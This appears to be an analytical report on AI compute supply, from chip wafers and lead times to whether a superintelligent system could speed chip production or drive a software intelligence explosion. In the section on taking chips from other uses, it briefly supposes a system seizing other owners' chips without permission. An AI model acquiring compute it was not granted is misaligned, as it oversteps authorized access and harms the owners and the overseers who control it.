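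Dean's estimate of AI's total wafer use was about right. If AI chips used 3% of 5- and 3-nanometer wafers in 2023 and their use doubled every year, they would have used 12% in 2025, which matches Epoch AI's estimate for the four largest designers. Dean's mistake was to treat the two nodes as a single pool. In 2026 Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their main AI chips to 3 nanometers, so spare 5-nanometer wafers were little help. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

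The world's total compute has stayed at or above Dean's forecast despite the shortage, because AI companies can outbid phone makers for wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometer wafers to AI in 2026 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. At Dean's estimate of six H100s per Rubin, that is 4.2 million H100-equivalents, about a tenth of the stock that Dean forecast for the end of the year. But once AI takes 86% of the wafers, few will be left to bid for, and further growth will depend on new or converted lines or a move to 2 nanometers.

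Those extra chips would also need memory and packaging. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027, so Dean was right about that limit. Analysts disagree about packaging. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the CoWoS shortage was easing, but a month later TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that it had persisted and spread to production equipment and materials.

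### How one developer can outgrow the world

An AI developer's compute can grow faster than the world's while its share of the total is rising. Dean expected the leading developer's share to grow by about 1.5 times a year, from around 5% at the end of 2024 to as much as 20% at the end of 2027. Its compute would then grow by 2.25 × 1.5 = 3.4 times a year.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. A developer can grow by renting chips that already exist, which adds nothing to the world's total. In 2026 Anthropic greatly increased its compute by agreeing to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

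If a developer's compute grows by a factor *g* each year and the world's by a factor *w*, the time it takes the developer's share to rise from *s*₀ to *s*₁ is

years = ln(*s*₁/*s*₀) / ln(*g*/*w*)

Epoch AI gives the example of two leading developers that together have 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's.

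How long this can last depends on the developer's starting share of the world's compute. At the growth rates in Epoch AI's example, a company with 10% would reach 100% in eight years, and one with 40% would do so in about three. Those starting shares are the low and high ends of the International AI Safety Report's range for a single owner.

Once a developer's share of the industry's compute stops rising, it can keep quadrupling its own compute only if the whole industry grows that fast. Epoch AI calculates that investment would have to more than double every year, even with computing power getting cheaper. Money is already getting tighter. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

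### Epoch AI's lead-time model

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors had enough money, because bigger projects take longer. It defines lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, including the time to build whatever the model needs.

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
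| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI also assumes that investors won't bet a trillion dollars at once and prefer to fund one step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. A longer lead time therefore delays each decision.

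In mid-2025, OpenAI had access to perhaps $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess is that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same dates. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 years at 2.2 times a year. Each of those yearly steps is about a third of a tenfold increase, so it makes every later step about 0.34 years longer. If *n* is the number of years the trend alone would need, the total time is

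*n* + 0.34 × *n*²/2

which is 5.3 + 4.8 = 10.1 years when *n* is 5.3. The trillion-dollar cluster therefore moves from late 2030 to the second half of 2035.

Most of the delay comes from assuming that investors wait for the results of each step before funding the next. If they didn't wait, the projects would overlap, and the cluster would be late only by the increase in lead time, which is 1.8 years. Lead time grows by one year with each tenfold increase in spending, and going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 tenfold increases.

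Epoch AI recognizes this weakness and says investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for revenue, while developers might shorten some projects or apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, compared with a more typical one to two years. Epoch AI also says that lead times might rise by only four months per tenfold increase, which would cut the delay in the calculation above to 1.6 years. But it is confident that lead times will lengthen, and warns that it may have missed some bottlenecks, such as training enough workers.

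So far investors don't seem to be waiting. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is about 3 times what it spent in 2025, well above the model's trend of 2.2 times. Nvidia is paying suppliers now for capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028. This spending doesn't refute the model, because OpenAI is still well below the scale at which Epoch AI expected the longest delays.

The table looks wrong, though, to tie new chip factories to a single developer investing $300 billion. TSMC is building them now because its customers together want more wafers than it can make. A developer can therefore face the longest lead times while its own spending is still modest. TSMC estimates that building and ramping up a factory takes three to five years, close to the table's four to five.

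### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The time horizon of frontier models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

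In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

Here *ε* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and *r* is how strongly algorithms improve with more experiments. Growth rates are logarithmic, so going from quadrupling each year to doubling each year halves the growth rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate *ε* at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for *r*, so the time horizon grows at about 0.9 times the rate of compute.

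If compute growth falls by half, the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. Going from tasks of one working day to tasks of one working month requires 4.4 doublings, which would take about five years instead of two and a half.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, as reported in September 2025, in which growth slows around 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

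The evidence for the formula is limited. The formula fits two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, quite well, but the largest models seem to gain slightly less than it predicts. If the shortfall is real, the delays grow, and a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. The formula also assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out a runaway speedup in which AI systems improve their own software without more chips.

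The slowdown in this forecast comes from the spending plans of one company, OpenAI, so it would happen even if factories could deliver chips immediately. OpenAI's growth can also differ from the world's for several years, as it has while OpenAI's share has risen.

### Which inputs are measured

All these models mix reported figures with judgments, often within a single number.

| Input | What companies report | What forecasters judge |
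|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometer wafers | TSMC's revenue from the node | Average price, about $17,000–22,000 a wafer |
| Packaging | Very little | Monthly capacity, from analysts' year-end figures |
| Memory | Some suppliers' HBM revenue | Market shares and prices |
| Chips sold | Nvidia's revenue and some shipment totals | Prices and product mix |
| OpenAI's compute | Power capacity at each year's end | Which chips use that power |
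| Future growth | Some expansion plans | Yields, demand and willingness to invest |

Wafer counts are among the more reliable estimates. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer shipments in 2025 were between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis', depending on the quarter. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's chips are the weakest, because they rest mostly on indirect evidence. Its range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, even though OpenAI disclosed its power capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the conversion from power to compute assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in roughly the same mix that Nvidia sold each year.

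Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from the chips' specifications for 8-bit arithmetic, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. When Epoch AI took those into account, it found that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for arithmetic alone. An accurate forecast of H100-equivalents can therefore still greatly underestimate growth in the capacity to run agents.

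Judgments about growth matter most because they compound. Dean divides growth each year by 1.2 to account for harder packaging and memory. Over three years, this becomes a division by 1.2³ = 1.73, which lowers the forecast number of chips for 2027 by 42%.

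## Could a superintelligent system shorten the delays, or do without new chips?

The forecasts above mostly assume that people and present-day AI design and make the chips. A superintelligent system, one that outperforms the best people at nearly all intellectual work, might do this much faster. It might also improve its own software, then use its greater ability to improve it further. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion if progress keeps speeding up.

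Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve only software and run it on existing chips, improve chip technology as well, or do both and also expand chip production with new factories and robots. A new algorithm can run the day someone writes it, while a new chip takes more than a year to reach volume and a new factory takes several years.

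### The case that hardware would hold AI back

A superintelligent system that thought of a thousand promising algorithms a day would still need chips to test which ones worked. Small tests use little compute but can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Other ideas work only at a large scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason before it answers would probably have been a waste of time.

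On this view, a superintelligent system would soon run short of chips for its experiments, and any better chips it designed would arrive too late to help. Epoch AI leans toward this view. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to work there, go further. In the podcast *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they consider an intelligence explosion implausible, although they expect the economy to double every year or two. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, in which AI progress slows in proportion to compute growth, is weaker support because it is built on the assumption that compute limits research.

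We can estimate the size of the slowdown using figures from Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan's scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI would take 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outdoing top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. During that time, the developer's compute doubles every six months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so compute growth alone doubles research speed every 12 months. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the 18 months.

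The work done in those 18 months, measured in months at the starting level of compute, is

(e^(18*γ*) − 1)/*γ* = 31.7, where *γ* = ln 2/12

If the developer got no more chips, the same progress would take about 32 months instead of 18. If its compute grew by a factor of 2.25 each year, it would take 21 to 22 months. The inputs are one group's judgments, but on these figures a lack of new chips would delay this progress by over a year without stopping it.

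### What better thinking could speed up

Other people expect AI to shorten the hardware delays themselves. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026) reports that AI is already cutting chip design from the usual 18 to 24 months to less than a year, and describes chip design as well suited to a loop in which AI improves itself. Dean also forecast that leading AI companies would automate the design of specialized chips in 2027.

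Faster design would shorten only part of the lead time. If design takes 52 weeks and the steps from tape-out to volume take 84, even instant design would cut the total by only 38%. To save more, a superintelligent system would also have to speed up the later steps, and some of those can't be shortened much.

| Stage | Ordinary time | What better thinking could shorten | What still takes physical time |
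|---|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | A year or more | Nearly all of it | Running tests on emulators |
| First masks | 2 weeks | Layout correction, sorting of harmless defects | Writing, etching, inspection |
| Production wafers | 17 weeks | Scheduling, maintenance planning | Processing the layers in order |
| Debugging and qualification | 18 weeks | Fault diagnosis, choice of tests | Stress tests |
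| Packaging and final test | 10 weeks | Scheduling | Bonding, testing, transport |
| Ramp | 26 weeks | Finding the causes of low yield | Processing wafers to check each fix |
| New factory | 3–5 years | Planning, permit applications | Construction, toolmaking, installation |

Wafers spend most of their 17 weeks in the factory waiting, so better scheduling could shorten that time. But if each layer needs 7 to 10 hours of processing, a chip with 90 layers takes 26 to 38 days even with no waiting. To go below that, the factory would need different machines or smaller batches, as Rapidus is trying to show.

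Better diagnosis could save more time on a new node. Suppose engineers would normally need six experiments, one after another, to find and fix the main causes of low yield, and each takes 141 days. A system that needed only two would save 564 days, or about a year and a half, even if the machines ran no faster.

Stress tests are harder to shorten, though a developer that uses its own chips could skip some of them and accept more failures.

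Permits cause part of the delay in building factories. Epoch AI reports that US federal environmental reviews took about four and a half years on average between 2010 and 2018, though it expects them to matter less now. An AI system could prepare the documents in hours, but officials would still have to approve them. Toolmakers also need 12 to 18 months to deliver important machines. Epoch AI accepts that robots might build faster and AI might plan projects better, but considers this very speculative.

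### What AI has already sped up in chip design

Nvidia has reported the largest time saving of any chip company. When it moves to a new node, it has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits that engineers assemble into a chip. This used to take eight people about ten months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, an AI program now does it overnight on one GPU.

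That is a large saving on one task, but it doesn't mean that Nvidia's chips arrive ten months earlier. Nvidia's engineers can work on other things while colleagues redraw the cells, and large customers get early versions of a node's design kit years before production. The comparison also leaves out the time Nvidia spent developing the program. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, says verification is still the "long pole" (the step that determines how long the whole job takes) and that AI is a long way from designing a chip without people.

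Cadence, which sells chip design software, says its new AI agent can cut some of that verification work from five weeks to less than a day, according to Stock Titan's *Cadence and NVIDIA Unveil Fully Autonomous AI Design Engineer for Chip Development* (2026). The figure covers only checks on the code that describes a chip, which are one part of the work before tape-out. Cadence planned to give only early customers access in the second half of 2026, so the public evidence is still mostly the company's own claim.

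Other systems can complete a small design from start to finish. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an AI agent a 219-word description of a simple processor. In 12 hours, the agent wrote the design, tested it against a simulator and produced a finished layout. The layout ran at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, a little below the requested 1.6. Without its memory, the processor covers about 0.0028 square millimeters, so about 285,000 copies would fit on an 800-square-millimeter AI die.

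Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a much larger project. Given a short brief and a research paper, the new version of the agent took 80 hours to design a circuit that compresses a language model's working memory. The circuit has 5,129 arithmetic units. Krishna and colleagues fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture, but didn't have it made as a separate chip. Because few simulation servers were available, the agent could test all 36 layers of the language model only on 64 tokens of text, a few sentences.

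Krishna and colleagues say a leading-edge chip usually takes 18 to 36 months to design. Comparing that with 80 hours would be misleading, because a leading-edge chip is vastly larger and nobody timed a human team on the same circuit. They also found that human review had become the main bottleneck, which may be more useful to know. A superintelligent system that people trusted to check its own work could remove that bottleneck, but a company might reasonably hesitate to spend tens of millions of dollars on masks for a design that no person understood.

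AI companies are investing in more capable design systems. *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, October 2026) describes a model that will operate the design software itself. Huxiu points out that chip companies keep most real designs private, so AI developers lack good training data. Nvidia has an advantage because it can train its models on the documents and code for every GPU it has designed.

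None of these projects has shown that AI can shorten the time between tape-out and volume. AI helped design OpenAI's Jalapeño, but the chip's first use was still planned for roughly a year after tape-out.

### A timeline from the first day

Suppose that a superintelligent system appears on January 1, 2027, when the world has 50 million H100-equivalents, and that its developer controls 10% of them. The world's total then multiplies by 2.25 each year for two years and by 1.7 each year after that, the rates in Dean's forecast, while the developer's share stays at 10%.

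| Time since the system appeared | World's AI compute (H100-equivalents) | Developer's 10% | What the system could have changed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50 million | 5 million | Software and the use of existing chips |
| 6 months | 75 million | 7.5 million | Repeat orders from the first day arrive |
| 12 months | 113 million | 11 million | Its first chip is in production |
| 18 months | 169 million | 17 million | Small numbers of its chip are in use |
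| 24 months | 253 million | 25 million | Its chip has reached volume |
| 3 years | 430 million | 43 million | The first new factories may reach full output |
| 5 years | 1.2 billion | 120 million | Most factories begun on the first day are at full output |

The system could run many copies of itself on the first day. Dean estimated that at the end of 2027, a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If that company has 20 million H100-equivalents, each copy needs about 1.2 of them. At the same efficiency, 6% of 5 million H100-equivalents could run 250,000 copies. Dean assumed specialized chips and much better algorithms, so the number of copies might be lower at first.

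Any extra chips the system had after six months would be existing designs. It could order more on its first day, but because production lines are already full, it would mostly be taking them from other buyers.

The dates for the new chip depend on several more assumptions. The system needs eight weeks to design and verify the chip for an established node. Masks, urgent sample wafers and packaging take 13 weeks. After four weeks of tests, the system finds a fault that requires a full respin and corrects it in a week. New samples take another 13 weeks. These pass after four weeks of tests, and the factory starts production at once. Production wafers take 17 weeks, packaging and testing take ten, and the ramp takes 26.

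| Weeks after the system appears | One respin | No respin | One respin, priority for every batch | No respin, priority for every batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape-out | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Production wafers start | 43 | 25 | 43 | 25 |
| Production wafers finish | 60 | 42 | 50 | 32 |
| First chips are ready | 70 | 52 | 60 | 42 |
| Output nears its planned level | 96 | 78 | 86 | 68 |

With one respin, the chip reaches volume after about 22 months. An ordinary project with a year of design and one respin would take about three years. The system saves 59 weeks, 44 of them before tape-out.

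Better verification might well avoid the respin, which would save 18 weeks. Giving every batch priority would cut the time to make production wafers from 17 weeks to seven, but it would be much harder to arrange because it would delay other wafers. If the new chip took 20% of a factory's wafers and each of those finished ten weeks sooner, the other 80% would take at least 2.5 weeks longer on average.

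Memory also becomes a problem in the fastest schedule, because the supplier would have to start making it in week 7, before the processor's design was finished. Memory production normally has to start eight weeks before the processor wafers, and giving the processors priority would lengthen that to 18 weeks. The system could use a standard type of memory, but someone would have to order it almost immediately.

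How much the chip adds to the world's compute depends on its quality and on how many wafers it gets. Suppose that at full output it takes a quarter of the wafers used for AI and does twice as much computing per wafer as the chips it replaces. Without the chip, the world's compute grows fivefold in 24 months. The chip adds about 7% to the world's compute by then in the schedule with one respin, and about 13% with no respin and priority for every batch.

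A chip that did ten times as much computing per wafer would matter more, adding about 60% even with the respin. The developer could also gain far more than the world as a whole if it got a quarter of the wafers and kept all of the new chips.

By the fifth year, about 80% of the world's compute would be less than three years old, so most of it could be chips the system designed. More of those chips could also come from factories it helped plan.

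### Taking chips and wafers from other uses

The quickest way to get more compute for research is to reassign existing chips. In Gan's scenario, the developer uses 50% of its compute for making AI more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Moving the customers' share to capabilities research would raise that research's compute by a factor of 1.9 and its speed by about 38%. The developer would lose the income that pays for its next chips, so it probably couldn't do this for long.

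Some companies could redirect more chips. Dean estimated that in late 2024, Google and Meta used only about 30% of their AI chips to develop advanced AI, while most of the rest ran recommendation systems. Using all of their chips for AI development would more than triple its compute but hurt the businesses that paid for the chips.

A developer could also rent chips from others, and small amounts are available quickly. According to Epoch AI, Google Cloud lets customers reserve up to 1,024 of its chips at a few days' notice or less. Getting most of the world's chips would be harder, because their owners have contracts and uses of their own. If a system took them over without permission, the owners could switch them off once they noticed. Even if a developer with 10% of the world's compute obtained all the rest, it would get only a single tenfold increase. By the square-root rule, its research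 would go about three times as fast.

Chipmakers can also move more wafers from phones to AI, which takes about half a year, but the possible gain is shrinking as AI's share grows. If AI chips used 60% of 3-nanometer wafers, taking the rest would raise their output by 67%. Chiam and colleagues expect the share to be 86% in 2027, when taking the rest would add only 16%.

### Designs prepared beforehand

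Earlier AI systems could design chips for the superintelligent system. A chip that taped out in mid-2025 and then followed the ordinary schedule would be near full output on January 1, 2027. A developer could also keep a finished design in reserve, with its masks made and samples tested. If the developer also had wafers and memory ready, the first chips would be about 27 weeks away, as with a repeat order.

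However, the earlier designers would have to guess what the later system needed. The agent built by Krishna and colleagues finished its chip design about six weeks after Google publicized the compression method the design uses. If engineers had sent that design to a factory in May 2026, the chip would have reached volume production around the end of 2027. By then a better method might have replaced the one wired into the chip. More flexible chips avoid this risk but give up some of the gain from specialization.

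FPGAs can run a new circuit without a new chip, but less efficiently. The same agent designed an encryption circuit that ran at 1 gigahertz on an FPGA and at 3.2 gigahertz in simulation as a 7-nanometer chip. The memory-compression circuit spread across three of the four dies in a large FPGA, but Krishna and colleagues estimate that a version with eight parallel units would need only 5.7 square millimeters as a 16-nanometer chip. FPGAs are therefore more useful for testing designs than for replacing a data center full of AI chips.

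### The case that existing chips are enough

Better software needs no masks or wafers, and it has already made models much more capable. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about ten each year, with an 80% range of two to 50. At the central estimate, a year of better algorithms and data helps the developer in the timeline more than two years of additional chips.

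Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that AI researchers could speed this up enormously without more hardware. Its main subject is an objection based on a standard economic formula:

speed of progress = (½*K*^*ρ* + ½*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *K* is compute and *L* is research labor, both relative to today's level, and *ρ* describes how easily labor can replace compute. If *ρ* is negative, adding labor helps less and less, and even unlimited labor can't raise the speed above 2^(−1/*ρ*) times today's. Epoch AI had pointed to a value of about −0.4 from US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about six times today's speed. Forethought cites estimates from across the economy that imply ceilings between two and 100.

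Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic studies mostly cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed about twofold, while AI could multiply research labor by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments.

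Forethought therefore thinks *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With 1,000 times today's research labor, progress would be about ten times as fast at −0.2 and 32 times as fast at 0. Limited compute would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion in its early stages, but it might stop one later.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected to how both sides use the formula, because its result depends heavily on an arbitrary starting point. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks at a tenth of the typical speed. Suppose the real world has 1,000 typical researchers, and so 10,000 times as much labor as Bob's. If we set the formula's starting point in Bob's world, with *ρ* at −0.2, those researchers make progress about 15 times as fast as Bob, and more labor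 could never raise progress above 32 times his speed. Superintelligent AI could then only about double today's speed. If we start from the real world instead, it could reach 32 times today's speed.

In a reply on LessWrong's copy of the essay, Davidson found it convincing that the ratio of labor to compute has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit, which is a related argument. But Davidson thought this was a weaker reply to people who believe progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments if the biggest runs use all the available compute. Forethought answers that such experiments have become scarcer over the past ten years, because the biggest runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

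One possible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that some algorithms bring larger gains in bigger models, so part of what looks like software progress may come from having more chips. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. If most progress works this way, it would slow down when compute stopped growing. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to modern models requires extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000. Much of the recent progress may also come from better training data, which might depend less on scale.

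In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried to measure whether software progress could sustain itself. They use *r* for the returns to research. If *r* is 1, doubling the total research effort doubles software efficiency. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes a larger one possible, and progress in the model speeds up without limit. If *r* is below 1, the feedback loop dies out.

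From OpenAI's growth, Ho and Whitfill's figures imply

*r* = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The numerator is the yearly growth rate of software efficiency. The denominator combines the growth rates of compute (1.3) and staff (0.85), weighted by their estimated importance. All the growth rates are logarithmic. If AI can increase only the labor, only about a third of *r* counts, or 0.32, which is well below the threshold.

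Their growth rate for software means its efficiency triples each year. With Epoch AI's estimate of ten times a year, the result rises to 0.66, which is still too low for an explosion. At 50 times a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it is 1.1, which is high enough. The available data therefore can't settle the question.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in less than a year. Epoch AI puts the chance of a similar event at about 15%. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60% chance of a smaller speedup, with more than three years of AI progress in less than one. They give about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time.

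If software did improve 100,000-fold in a year, the waiting times for chips would hardly matter during that year. A developer with 5 million H100-equivalents could train models that would have required 500 billion with the old software, about 2,000 times the world total two years into the timeline. If software improved only tenfold, new chips would account for a large part of the progress.

Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the question directly by randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they improve their algorithms. They also want to know how often an idea that works in a small training run still works in a large one. Only a few companies could do the most informative version of that test, because it needs as much compute as training a leading model.
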